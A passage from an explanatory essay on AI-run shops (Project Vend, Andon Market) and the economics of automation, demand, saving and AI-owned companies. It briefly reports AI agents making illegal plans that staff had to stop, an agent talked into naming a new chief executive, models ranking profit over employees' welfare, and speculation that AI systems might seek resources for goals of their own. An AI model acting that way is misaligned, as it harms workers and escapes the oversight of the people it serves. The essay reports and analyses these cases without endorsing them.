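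Simulations can miss problems that people cause, such as someone talking an agent into naming a new chief executive, unless a programmer has thought of them. Anthropic saw this as a reason to run a real shop. But a simulation can isolate one decision. After the dismissal, Andon Labs replayed the case with seven leading models. It also gave models a series of choices between the interests of the business and those of its staff. LobsterBlog reports that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, chose the employees' interests 63 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose those of the business 74 percent of the time. Petersson said that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests, according to etailment.

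Skyfall AI, a company in Toronto and San Francisco, announced in July 2026 that it would buy a business that already has customers, for up to $1 million, and install an AI chief executive (BetaKit, *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada*, 2026). Its backers include several investment firms (Hemmadi, *Skyfall AI wants to buy a small tech business*, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people would keep the legal duties, such as signing the purchase, opening bank accounts and filing taxes.

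Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue within six months. Even if it had bought a business on the day of the announcement, the six months would end in January 2027, so the plan does not yet provide any evidence. An existing business would be a better test than a new boutique in one respect, because its earlier accounts would show how it performed when people ran it. But a company could double its revenue by spending heavily on advertising or selling below cost, so profit would be a more informative measure.

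### What people supplied

The experiments involved many people. The table lists who provided the money, employed the workers, did the physical work, watched the agents and stepped in when something went wrong.

| Business | Capital | Legal employer | Physical work | Monitoring | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Anthropic and Andon Labs, for the people who helped | Staff of both companies stocked the shelves | A person checked purchases | Staff stopped illegal plans and restored the "CEO" |
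| Andon Market | Andon Labs ($100,000 and the lease) | Andon Labs | Clerks | Automatic alerts and Andon Labs staff | Andon Labs on labour law, clerks on daily mistakes |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs ($21,000 and the lease) | Presumably Andon Labs | Baristas | Andon Labs | Baristas changed the menu, Andon Labs changed the model |
| Project Deal | Anthropic ($100 each) and the participants' own goods | Anthropic | Participants exchanged the goods | Anthropic, mostly afterwards | Nobody while the agents traded |

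Petersson has nevertheless claimed that his company's businesses have no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has a point about routine decisions. In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, on the store's website, Luna lists the bank account, purchasing, hiring and the phone system among the things it controls. Petersson also told Ynet that the oversight was meant to show what the agent could do, not to steer it in real time. The empty display in Stockholm supports him, because a human manager with any say over the orders would surely have restocked it.

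But people at Andon Labs still make the larger decisions. They chose the premises, the budget and the goal, and they decide when to overrule the agent. They also pick the model, which may affect employees more than any single order or shift, because the models treated staff so differently in the tests. The dismissal shows people's role most clearly, since Luna didn't act until they asked it to and couldn't complete the decision without them. It would be more accurate to say that no person makes most of the everyday decisions.

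The founders respond to the poor results by saying that models will keep improving and that they can swap in a better one. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely, though they remained optimistic, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Project Vend partly supports their view, since it went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks in less than a year. However, Anthropic also changed the tools and procedures during that period, so nobody can tell how much the better model contributed. The newer models at the café and Andon Market haven't yet had a comparable effect.

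The samples are also very small. Many shops run by people lose money in their first months, and one boutique and one café can't show whether AI managers do worse. Testing that would require giving human managers the same lease, the same $100,000 and the same instructions, preferably in several cities. More cases may come from Pion, a platform Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that lets other people hand a business over to agents. It is still a research preview with a waiting list.

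The small sample weakens conclusions about profit more than conclusions about human help. People supplied the capital and did the physical work in all four cases, and a better language model wouldn't change that. It could need less monitoring and fewer rescues, as happened in Project Vend, and it could choose stock that more people want. Cheaper AI alone wouldn't have made Andon Market profitable, because even if Luna had cost nothing to run, the store's $20,000 in sales would have covered only about half of its rent. Andon Labs plans to keep the store going for the full three years of the lease, at a total rent of $270,000. Unless sales rise several times over, the store will stay open only as long as its owners are willing to cover its losses.

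## Who would buy the output

Andon Market had plenty of stock and a manager that ran around the clock, but too few customers. Many people expect an automated economy to have the same problem, because workers who lose their wages to machines would have less to spend. Whether production would then stop depends on how much of the lost spending other buyers could replace.

### The lost-buyers objection

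The usual argument is that automation removes wages, wages pay for most consumption, and nothing replaces the lost consumption. Firms would then have nobody to sell to, and the economy would stop. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, gives a version in which wages fall to zero, demand collapses and firms make goods they cannot sell. His equations describe only production, so the collapse in demand is an extra assumption. They don't establish the fall in wages either, because the wage in his formula rises without limit as the number of workers approaches zero.

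Automation could also reduce wages as a share of income without reducing total wages, as in the earlier example of Restrepo's argument. The objection is much more serious if total wages fall too.

It is hard to say how much consumption depends on wages, but rich households do a lot of the buying. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reports an estimate by Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Analytics, that the top 10 percent of American earners accounted for 49.2 percent of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1989. A review by the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, cites another Moody's figure, that this group's spending grew by 62 percent in five years, before adjusting for inflation.

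Estimates of the rich's share of consumer spending differ, and it is unclear whether that share has grown at all. High-income households account for an average of 57.2 percent in Zandi's data but 38.3 percent in a government survey, though the survey misses some of what people buy (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics finds that the wealthiest households' share has stayed at roughly 40 percent for 25 years, according to Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026). These estimates may not cover exactly the same households.

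Many people in the top 10 percent live on large salaries, so even the highest estimate wouldn't show that an economy can do without wages. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional scenario by the investment research firm Citrini Research, uses similar figures to argue that losing well-paid office jobs would reduce spending far more than losing the same number of other jobs.

### A worked example

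Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year and has no government or foreign trade. Workers receive 60 in wages and spend 95 percent of it, or 57. Owners receive 40 and spend 37.5 percent, or 15. Firms invest 28 in new machines and buildings. Total spending is 57 + 15 + 28 = 100, so firms sell everything they make.

Automation then cuts wages to 10 percent of income, and the other 90 percent goes to owners. If both groups spend the same fractions of their income as before, consumption at an output of 100 is

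(0.95 × 10) + (0.375 × 90) = 43.25

Firms can still sell 100, but only if investment rises to about 57, twice its old level. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, put American investment in AI at about 2 percent of GDP early that year. The extra 29 in this example is more than 14 times that share.

If investment stays at 28, total spending is only 71. Firms cut production to 71, which lowers incomes, so spending drops to 59, then 53, then 51. Output settles where it equals the spending it generates:

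Y = 0.4325Y + 28, so Y = 28 ÷ 0.5675 ≈ 49

The economy shrinks by half but does not stop. The owners are no worse off, because they started with 40 and now have 90 percent of 49, or 44. They might therefore feel little pressure to do anything about the slump.

Investment may not stay at 28, since few firms would order new machines while half of their old ones stood idle. Suppose instead that firms always invest 28 percent of what they sell. Spending then falls short of output at every level, and output goes from 100 to 71, 51, 36 and eventually zero. The lost-buyers objection is correct in this case, but only because every kind of spending shrinks in proportion to sales. Any spending that continues regardless, such as by a government or a family living off its fortune, keeps output from falling to zero.

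The table shows the main possibilities, rounded to whole numbers. "Workers" includes people who have lost their jobs.

| Case | Workers buy | Owners buy | Firms invest | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 57 | 15 | 28 | 100 |
| Wages collapse, nothing else changes | 5 | 17 | 28 | 49 |
| Firms double their investment | 10 | 34 | 57 | 100 |
| Owners spend 69% of their income | 10 | 63 | 28 | 100 |
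| Government moves 50 from owners to workers | 57 | 15 | 28 | 100 |

An automated economy can therefore keep going without wages, but it needs owners, firms or governments to replace the lost spending. Replacing only part of it also helps. For example, if owners spent half their income, output would settle at about 62 instead of 49.

### What could replace the lost spending

Firms could buy much of the output themselves, as they do in von Neumann's economy. New machines count as final demand, so a fast-growing machine economy could sell most of its output to expanding firms, provided that someone saved enough to pay for it and owners kept wanting more capacity. Nersisyan and Wray (2026), in *Plutonomy—the AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis*, point out that some of today's AI investment is circular. A technology company invests in a start-up by giving it credits for computing services, which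 the start-up then uses to buy those services from the same company. Both then look more valuable, but an investment boom of this kind could end suddenly.

Owners could also consume more. Citadel Securities notes that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work only 15 hours a week by the early 21st century. Productivity rose as he expected, but people mostly used the gains to buy more things instead of working less. This is good evidence that whole populations keep finding new things to want, but weaker evidence that a small group of owners, who can already afford nearly everything, would almost double the share of their income that they spend.

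Lower prices would help people with little money buy more. If AI makes goods cheaper to produce, competing firms will probably pass on some of the savings. However, debts don't shrink when prices do, so a family whose income halves still owes the same mortgage payment even if its groceries cost half as much.

Falling interest rates are the usual remedy when people want to save more than firms want to invest. A machine that earns 4 percent of its cost a year is worth buying with a loan at 2 percent but not at 5 percent. Lower rates also tend to raise share prices, which makes owners richer and more willing to spend. But an idle machine earns nothing at any interest rate, and a central bank can't push rates far below zero because savers could hold cash instead. Nersisyan and Wray argue that low rates after the 2008 financial crisis did little to create jobs and mainly raised asset prices. If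 that happened again, the extra spending would come mostly from the rich and would depend on share prices staying high.

Transfers are the most direct solution, because they can exactly restore the original pattern of spending. In the example, the government would have to take 50 of the owners' income of 90, or 56 percent. It would also need new taxes, because the American government gets most of its revenue from taxing people's work, as Citrini Research points out. Citadel Securities expects democratic governments to respond to mass displacement with transfers or regulation. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is one such transfer.

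### Ghost GDP

In February 2026, Citrini Research published a fictional memo dated June 2028, which it called "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and American share prices have fallen by 38 percent. Commentators use the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. In one example, a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but generates none of the spending on apartments and restaurant meals that those workers would.

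The slump reinforces itself because firms replace staff with AI, the displaced workers spend less, and firms with weaker sales cut costs by buying more AI. In one illustration, a company reduces its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million even though it spends four times as much on AI, so weak sales don't slow automation.

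By the same figures, AI suppliers receive $15 million of the $30 million that employees lose. The other $15 million goes to the company's owners or, if it cuts its prices, to its customers. A slump follows only if these people and firms spend or invest much less of the money than the employees did.

That could easily happen for a few years. In the scenario, the labour share falls from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2028. In the worked example, a ten-point fall from 60 to 50 percent would reduce output by 17 percent if investment stayed the same. Raising investment by about 6 percent of the original output would prevent this, so the gap is large but not impossible to fill.

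Citrini Research also suggests why help might come late. Well-paid workers who lose their jobs can live on savings for two or three quarters, so the first official figures understate the problem. Lenders also gave many of these workers mortgages on the assumption that their incomes would last. Cutting interest rates would ease the pressure on banks and borrowers, but it wouldn't bring back a $180,000 salary if an AI agent could do the same job for $200 a month.

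Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the essay, though fiction, may have helped cause that week's fall in the stock market. Cingari (2026) reported in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* that Gerard MacDonell, an economic analyst, objected that production generates income. Citadel Securities argued that demand can't collapse while measured output rises, because the national accounts count every sale as both output and spending. It said a lasting slump would require faster adoption of AI, almost total replacement of workers, unlimited computing power, hardly any new investment and no response from governments. It also expected the price of computing to rise as firms automated more, until some workers were cheaper than machines.

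These objections are stronger against a permanent collapse than against a temporary slump. Production generates income, but people and firms may not spend all of it. In the worked example, an output of 100 generates an income of 100, of which they at first spend only 71. The accounting argument counts against "ghost GDP" as a lasting condition, since firms eventually stop making what they can't sell. But in Citrini's scenario GDP falls in 2027, which is consistent with the national accounts. A slump also doesn't require machines to replace almost everyone, as the ten-point fall in the labour share shows.

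The economy showed little sign of such a slump in the first half of 2026. Citadel Securities cited an unemployment rate of 4.28 percent in February and an 11 percent annual rise in job postings for software engineers. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that unemployment was fairly steady and that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the first quarter. These figures are weak evidence of what would happen if AI displaced a large part of the workforce, because it had not yet done so.

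### Why firms might not hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms may keep replacing workers with AI even when they can see that layoffs will reduce their sales. Suppose ten firms sell to each other's workers. Each firm can replace a worker who costs $100 a day with AI that costs $40. The worker has no other income and was spending $90 a day, split evenly among the ten firms. A firm that replaces one worker saves $60 a day and loses only $9 in sales, because the other nine firms bear the rest of the loss. But if all ten firms do the same, each loses $90 in sales and ends up $30 a day worse off.

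No firm gains by holding back on its own, so an informal agreement to limit layoffs would probably fail. The problem gets worse with more competitors, since each bears a smaller part of the loss it causes. Under milder assumptions, the two economists find that firms in a highly competitive market automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group. Those assumptions are that AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the firms' goods, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay.

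Owners can solve the problem if they spend enough. Under the milder assumptions, they would have to spend half of what they save through automation on the firms' goods. In the ten-firm example, they would have to spend 150 percent of it, which is impossible. A basic income would help people buy things but wouldn't change a firm's reasons for replacing workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore recommend a tax on automation equal to the sales that other firms lose. Here the tax would be $81 per worker, which is more than the $60 saving.

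In the basic version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms make as much as ever and prices fall until customers can afford all of it, so profits fall but production doesn't. They argue that modeling only one sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. But it can also overstate the problem, because the model leaves out any demand that comes from the $40 a day firms pay for AI. In a whole economy, that money would be income for chip makers and power companies, which could spend or invest it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a vulnerability and don't claim that the crisis has begun.

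The United States economy relied heavily on the rich in the 1920s. Nersisyan and Wray, drawing on a history by the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, describe rising productivity, fairly stagnant wages and a top 5 percent receiving about a third of all personal income. Growth depended on investment and luxury spending. When investment slowed at the end of the decade, other buyers didn't make up the difference. GDP fell by half, partly because prices fell, and unemployment reached 25 percent. Galbraith also blamed fraud, weak banks and unpaid foreign debts, so the Depression is not a clean test of how inequality affects demand. It does show that production can continue through a very deep slump.

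### AI agents as buyers

AI agents already buy things. Luna ordered candles for Andon Market, and the agents in Project Deal haggled over snowboards, but they were spending money that belonged to people or companies. Citrini Research imagines shopping agents that work constantly in the background by 2027, comparing prices for protein bars and avoiding card fees of 2 to 3 percent. That would hurt card companies and brands that rely on customers' habits, but it wouldn't add consumers, because each agent would be spending its user's income.

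*When AIs become consumers* (Rushkoff, 2025) describes a more radical idea, which Rushkoff attributes to technology billionaires and doubts will work. Companies would pay AI agents in cryptocurrency, and the agents would spend it on the energy, memory, network access and processing power they need to do their jobs. Businesses would then have trillions of AI customers instead of nine billion human ones.

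When AI agents buy goods and services to produce something else, those purchases are inputs, which do not count as final demand. However many agents trade inputs, someone must still buy the final product. Suppose a household pays an accounting firm $150 for a tax return. The firm pays an AI agent $100 to prepare it, the agent pays a data centre $80 for computing power, and the data centre pays $30 for electricity. Only the household's $150 is final demand. If the household stops buying tax returns, the firm has no reason to hire the agent, and the agent has no reason to buy computing power.

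The agent in this example has $20 left over. Normally its owner would keep the money, as Andon Labs would have kept any profit that Luna made. If the agent kept it and bought a server to do more work, that would be investment. The agent would be a consumer only if it spent the money on something it wanted for its own sake.

People also buy things they need for work, such as bus tickets and lunch. Statisticians count these purchases as consumption because households make them. Von Neumann instead treated workers' necessities as an input to production. If statisticians counted AI agents as households, the agents' electricity would be recorded as final demand. But the change would not give anyone a new reason to produce things unless the agents wanted more than the means to keep working.

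Some people expect humans to remain the only consumers. Citrini Research puts machines' spending on discretionary goods at zero. A current AI system has no evident use for cars or holidays, and it doesn't seem to lose anything when its owner switches it off. On this view, production makes sense only while some person wants the result, and an economy that invested only to support further investment would be a bubble that eventually burst.

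Others think demand from AI systems themselves could sustain an economy. An agent told to expand a business and given control of its profits could keep buying equipment long after its owner had lost interest. More capable systems might also develop lasting goals of their own and seek energy, computing power or security to pursue them. Most of these purchases would count as investment, so they could fill the gap in the worked example even if machines consumed nothing.

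The disagreement is therefore partly about what future AI systems will be like and partly about whether people will let them keep money. The experiments so far give little support to the idea of machine consumers. Luna controlled a bank account, but its goal of making a profit came from Andon Labs. An economy in which a few rich people do most of the buying is much easier to imagine, because it requires only a further concentration of wealth.

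### Production for a few rich owners

In 2005, strategists at Citigroup told investors that the United States, Britain and Canada had become "plutonomies", economies in which the richest households drive spending. According to Nersisyan and Wray, the strategists thought spending by the bottom 80 percent had become unimportant to such an economy. More recently, Fortune reported a Moody's estimate that spending by the bottom 80 percent of Americans has grown by 4.5 percent since the pandemic, apparently per year, while inflation was 3.9 percent. These households have therefore barely increased their purchases in real terms.

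GDP in the worked example would stay at 100 if either owners' consumption or investment filled the gap left by collapsing wages, but the economy would make different things. Suppose that one person in every hundred is an owner. Before automation, the owner buys about 26 times as much as each of the other 99 people. If wages collapse and owners' consumption fills the gap, the owner buys about 650 times as much as each of them. The owner would not eat 650 times as much bread, so bakeries and clothing factories would shrink while firms that build yachts or private hospitals expanded. If investment filled the gap instead, more than half of output would be machines and buildings.

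Most people wouldn't necessarily be poorer than they are now. If automation also raised output tenfold, to 1,000, wages at 10 percent of output would be 100, and workers would buy 95 instead of the original 57. But this depends on machines making the things workers buy, and on the prices of those things falling.

Production for a few people would probably also be less stable. Losing one customer matters much more to a shipyard with ten customers than to a carmaker with a million. Rich people's spending also depends on the stock market, partly because they can borrow against their shares instead of selling them. Nersisyan and Wray cite figures showing that the richest 1 percent of Americans own half of all shares. Axios reports that researchers at the New York Fed have asked whether a fall in the markets could hurt retail spending for this reason.

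Rushkoff suggests that if owners no longer need most people as workers or customers, those people could benefit by going back to producing for each other and treating food and housing as shared resources instead of investments. People without wages could still cook, teach and repair things for their neighbours. But they would need land, energy and tools, and Rushkoff expects competition for energy.

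### What stays scarce

In the fully automated society that Ikeuchi imagines, prices are still needed because they show which resources are scarce. Land in a city centre, for example, stays scarce even if machines can make more cars. Ikeuchi also mentions things that not everyone can have at once, however much the economy produces, such as social attention or a quiet natural setting.

An owner who pays $50 million for an existing estate adds almost nothing to final demand, because the money goes to the seller and nothing new is made. If owners put their extra income into land and existing shares, the prices of these assets would rise, but the gap in the worked example would remain until someone spent the money on new goods. Competition for status could help close the gap, because only one person can have the largest yacht, and the others may keep ordering bigger ones.

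Scarce land could also undermine a basic income. Suppose a person receives $2,000 a month and spends $1,000 on rent and $1,000 on everything else. Automation then makes everything else 90 percent cheaper, but richer bidders push the rent up to $2,000. The same apartment and goods now cost $2,100 a month, so the person is worse off despite the cheaper goods.

Ikeuchi suggests that a basic income might include more than money, such as an energy quota and access to basic healthcare and education. If data centres bid up the price of electricity, a fixed sum of money would buy less of it, but a quota in kilowatt-hours would still power the same number of homes.

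## Who would pay for continued automation

Buyers can keep existing machines busy, but building new ones requires savings, and part of those savings comes from workers. If automation cuts wages before machines earn enough to make up for the loss, there could be too little money to continue automating.

In the previous section's example, workers save 3 of their 60 in wages, and owners save 25 of their 40. If wages fall by 20, workers save 1 less. Owners need only 1.6 of extra income to replace that saving, because they save a much larger share of what they earn. The lost saving is therefore a serious problem only if the new machines take years to pay off, or if their owners spend most of their income.

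### Breakaway

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a draft from October, ask when automation can pay for itself. Their economy has three inputs: ordinary capital K, such as buildings and machine tools, human labour L, and artificial labour Λ (the Greek letter lambda). Artificial labour is machine capacity that does work people used to do and that investors can buy, own and multiply like capital. A data centre full of AI agents would be an example. Output is

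Y = K^α N^(1 − α), where N = [(1 − β)a^θ L^ρ + βΛ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

N is the combined work of people and machines, and α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. The automation frontier β is the share of tasks that artificial labour does. The term a^θ measures how much AI helps people with the tasks they still do, and ρ again sets how easily machine and human work replace each other.

People save a fixed fraction of each kind of income. The economy reaches breakaway when saving out of capital and artificial-labour income alone can pay for continued automation:

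s_K × capital income + s_Λ × artificial-labour income ≥ required investment

Here s_K and s_Λ are the two saving rates. The required investment replaces whatever wears out and automates further tasks at a given pace. It doesn't have to enlarge the stock of machines, so an economy could reach breakaway without anything like the yearly doubling in Binder's calculation.

Suppose that, of a total output of 100, capital earns 35, artificial labour earns 10 and workers earn 55. Owners save 60 percent of the 45 earned by capital and artificial labour, which gives 27. If continued automation requires investment of 30, workers have to supply the other 3, or about 5.5 percent of their wages.

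Firms then automate more tasks, although artificial labour does them worse than people did. Output falls to 95, but artificial-labour income rises to 17. Capital still receives 35 percent of output, so its income drops to 33.25.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 95 |
| Capital income | 35 | 33.25 |
| Artificial-labour income | 10 | 17 |
| Wages | 55 | 44.75 |
| Saving from capital and artificial labour | 27 | 30.15 |
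| Required investment | 30 | 30 |
| Surplus | −3 | 0.15 |

The economy is 5 percent poorer, but it can now keep automating without workers' savings. If each group's share of income had stayed the same, output would have had to rise to 111 to make this possible. Who receives the income can therefore matter more than how much the economy produces.

Breakaway can also be lost. In the simplest version of the model, automating a given share of tasks costs more when people have fewer tasks left. If the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is 2, the table corresponds to a rise in β from about 20 to 34 percent. If 1 of the original 30 goes towards automating new tasks, that cost would rise to about 1.2, enough to turn the surplus into a small shortfall. Breakaway lasts only if each step in automation adds at least as much to saving as it does to the cost.

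The required pace is an assumption too. If firms automated slowly enough to need only 27, the economy in the first column would reach breakaway with no change in anyone's income. Edhan and Hellman also take the pace as given, so they don't explain why firms would automate tasks that machines do worse.

### Workers after breakaway

An economy that no longer needs workers' savings may still need their work. Edhan and Hellman assume that a job needs a person until machines can do all of its core tasks. If a job has ten such tasks, and machines are equally likely to take over any of them,

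share of jobs that still need a person = 1 − β^10

When machines do 34 percent of all tasks, as in the example, over 99.9 percent of these jobs still need a person. That share falls to 65 percent when machines do 90 percent of tasks, and to about 10 percent when they do 99 percent. Real jobs may disappear sooner, because the tasks in one job tend to be similar and a machine that learns one may soon learn the rest.

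Near full automation, total wages and the number of jobs shrink together, so average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise. A few people could still earn very high wages after nearly all wage income has disappeared.

In this model, adding artificial labour always increases owners' saving, but it can raise or lower wages. Wages fall if the elasticity of substitution is above 1 ÷ α, which is about 2.9 in the example. In the "before" column, 10 percent more artificial labour would raise total wages by about 0.2 percent at an elasticity of 2 and lower them by about 0.2 percent at an elasticity of 5.

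Edhan and Hellman also consider when investors would choose to stop using workers' savings. They assume that raising this money has extra costs, such as fees and contracts, and that replacing it quickly is expensive. Under these assumptions, investors who expect wages to fall may start gradually replacing workers' savings while the money is still worth raising.

The fixed saving rates are the most important assumption. In the "after" column, breakaway requires owners to save at least 59.7 percent of their income, so it would fail if they saved 59 percent instead of 60. In the model, firms also sell everything they make and all saving becomes investment, which excludes the slump in demand that heavy saving can cause. Finally, ρ lies between 0 and 1, which rules out the human bottlenecks that capped output in earlier examples.

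### When the next generation saves too little

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) reaches a much gloomier result by changing who saves. People in its model live for two periods. The young do unskilled work and invest half their wages in machines and their own skills. The old live off these investments and spend everything. In the model's third period, machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive at the work the young do.

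| Period | Wage of the young | Stock of machines | Output | Lifetime well-being of those young in this period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.10 | 1.13 | 18.1 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 1.13 | 18.1 | 11.22 |
| 3 (better machines) | 2.53 | 1.13 | 51.9 | 5.70 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.72 | 27.7 | 4.58 |
| 5 and later | 2.03 | 0.57 | 22.7 | 4.58 |

The people who are old when the better machines arrive gain enormously. The young earn half as much as before, so they save half as much, and the next generation starts with fewer machines and skills. Every later generation is worse off than if the better machines had never been invented.

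People suffer lasting harm, but output settles 25 percent above its original level because half as many machines, each ten times as productive, do five times the work.

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, describe a similar decline among programmers. Their code runs on machines to produce goods without further human work, and much of it stays useful for decades. A boom in programming raises pay at first, but firms need fewer new programmers as old code accumulates. Pay then falls, the young save less, and the economy ends up with plenty of code but too few machines to run it on. Everyone still has a job, though at low pay. Kotlikoff has since extended the argument to generative AI, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*

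These losses are not inevitable, even in models of this type. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find in *Robots* that later generations are more likely to lose when the saving rate is low. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots hurt later generations but large ones help them.

A government could also make up for the missing saving. In one of Sachs and Kotlikoff's examples, the government takes about a fifth of the old generation's machines when productivity jumps, maintains them, and pays the rest of what they earn to the young. The old still reach a well-being score of 10.48, nearly double the original 5.76, and every later generation scores above 16. By contrast, Benzell and colleagues find that forcing firms to make their code open source can make the long-run outcome worse.

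The gloomy result depends heavily on the assumption that old people spend all their income from machines. This makes s_K zero in the breakaway condition, so income from machines can never fund their replacements. Real companies save on their owners' behalf, as voestalpine did when it kept about 70 percent of its profit. A saving rate of zero is therefore implausible, though one company's accounts can't show that 60 percent is right for a whole economy.

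### When owners save more as they get richer

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, assumes that workers save nothing and still finds that an economy with a lot of AI capital can sustain itself. Owners in his model save more as they become richer, so they accept a lower return. He draws on research finding that wealthy households spend less of each additional dollar.

Suppose machines earn 3 percent a year after wear and tear. Owners with total wealth of 100 might require at least 5 percent to keep that much in machines, while owners with 1,000 might accept 2 percent. The poorer owners would then let their stock of machines shrink, while the richer ones would keep building until they ran short of power, data or useful places to put AI. The same technology can therefore lead to either a small stock of machines or a large one, depending on whether owners' wealth starts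 below or above a threshold.

An economy that starts with the small stock of machines won't cross the threshold if investors value machines correctly. It needs a period of excessive optimism, in which high share prices encourage companies to build machines and owners consume less to pay for them. The optimism fades as the expected profits fail to appear. For example, investors might at first expect an extra return of 4 percentage points a year, then 2 points after four years and 1 point after twelve. If the economy crosses the threshold in time, share prices still fall, but the machines remain and owners keep paying for them. Otherwise, the stock of machines shrinks back to where it started.

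Wages never fall below their starting level in this model, and they end up higher if the boom succeeds, even though workers' share of income falls. This is because companies add ordinary capital along with AI, so workers have at least as much equipment to work with as before. The young workers in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model have no such protection.

Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so they can't show whether the current boom is near such a threshold. He cites a finding that yields on long-term American government bonds fall around major AI releases, which fits his prediction of lower interest rates in the long run. But investors might also buy bonds because they expect AI to cause job losses and a recession, so this is fairly weak evidence for his explanation.

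### The money behind AI investment in 2026

Companies pay for data centres and chips out of their own profits, by borrowing, and by raising money from outside investors. Some of what they borrow or raise comes from workers' pensions. Citadel Securities estimated this spending at about 2 percent of American GDP for early 2026. At the saving rates in the earlier example, workers save 3 percent of national income, which could cover all of this spending if none of their savings went into houses or other businesses.

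Workers could not finance the much faster expansion that Binder describes, in which half of all output is invested. If wages were 10 percent of total income and workers saved 5 percent of their wages, they would supply only 0.5 percent of total income, out of the 50 percent needed. Owners would have to supply the other 49.5 percent by saving 55 percent of their own income. That is less than the 62.5 percent they save at the start of the earlier example, so workers' savings matter mainly during the transition.

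A cloud computing company comes closest to the self-financing that breakaway requires when it spends its profits on new servers. But those profits can include other people's savings. If a start-up pays its computing bill with investors' money, the cloud company records ordinary revenue, and the servers it buys with the profit appear self-financed. The circular deals that Nersisyan and Wray describe make this outside funding harder to see. A better sign of breakaway would be AI services that earn enough from their final customers to pay for replacing and expanding the equipment.

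Borrowing works well if machines pay for themselves quickly. The owner of Binder's robot could repay a loan in six weeks and buy the next robot from its earnings. Returns that high would lead investors to buy many more robots, and competition would lower the price of the robots' work. If the price fell by 90 percent, repayment would take over a year, and lenders would have to worry about what the robot would earn by then.

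Pensions combine saving out of wages with saving out of capital income. Contributions from pay stop if the worker loses the job, but the fund can keep reinvesting dividends. Neither kind of saving necessarily pays for new machines. When a fund buys existing shares in an AI company, the money goes to the previous shareholder. The company gets money to build with only if it issues new shares or bonds. Still, heavy buying raises the share price, which makes it cheaper to raise money by issuing new shares. In Caballero's model, this is how optimism leads to investment.

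Pensions also expose workers to losses that his model leaves out because it assumes workers own nothing. Someone with $100,000 in a pension fund that holds 30 percent of its assets in AI companies would lose $15,000 if those shares fell by half. A boom could therefore leave the economy with more machines and higher wages, while some of the workers who helped pay for it lose part of their retirement savings.

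## Who may own and sign for a company without people

Even if machines earned enough to pay for their own replacements, a legal person would have to own the money and sign the orders. A legal person is someone or something that the law allows to own property, sign contracts and be sued. People and companies are legal persons but AI agents are not, so agents do business through a legal person.

### What a business has to do in law

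A business has to own things, hold a bank account, make binding contracts, employ staff, pay tax and answer lawsuits. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, points out that a program could do little of this alone. It could lock up people's data and collect a ransom in bitcoin, but it couldn't use the money to lease an office, open a bank account or order goods from Amazon. It could pose as a human, but that involves fraud, and business partners would eventually expect to meet the person.

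An agent can still do much of the practical work, as the table shows.

| What a business must do | What an AI agent can do | Who does it in law |
|---|---|---|
| Own property | Choose and order stock | The person or company that buys it |
| Hold a bank account | Make payments | The account holder |
| Sign contracts | Find suppliers and agree terms | The person or company using the agent |
| Employ people | Interview applicants and set shifts | The employer, which at Andon Market is Andon Labs |
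| Pay tax | Keep accounts and prepare returns | The owner or the company |
| Answer lawsuits | Find a lawyer and supply records | The person or company sued |

Digital currency is a partial exception. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) argued that Bitcoin lets software do business on its own account without a bank. For everything else, software would need a company, so the question is whether a company needs any people in it.

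### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks an American limited liability company (LLC) can do without people. An LLC's owners, called members, are generally not liable for its debts. Members govern the company through an operating agreement, a private contract they can write largely as they like.

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out four steps. Suppose a programmer writes software that buys spare computer storage and resells it online.

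1. She registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever the software determines.
3. She transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. She withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

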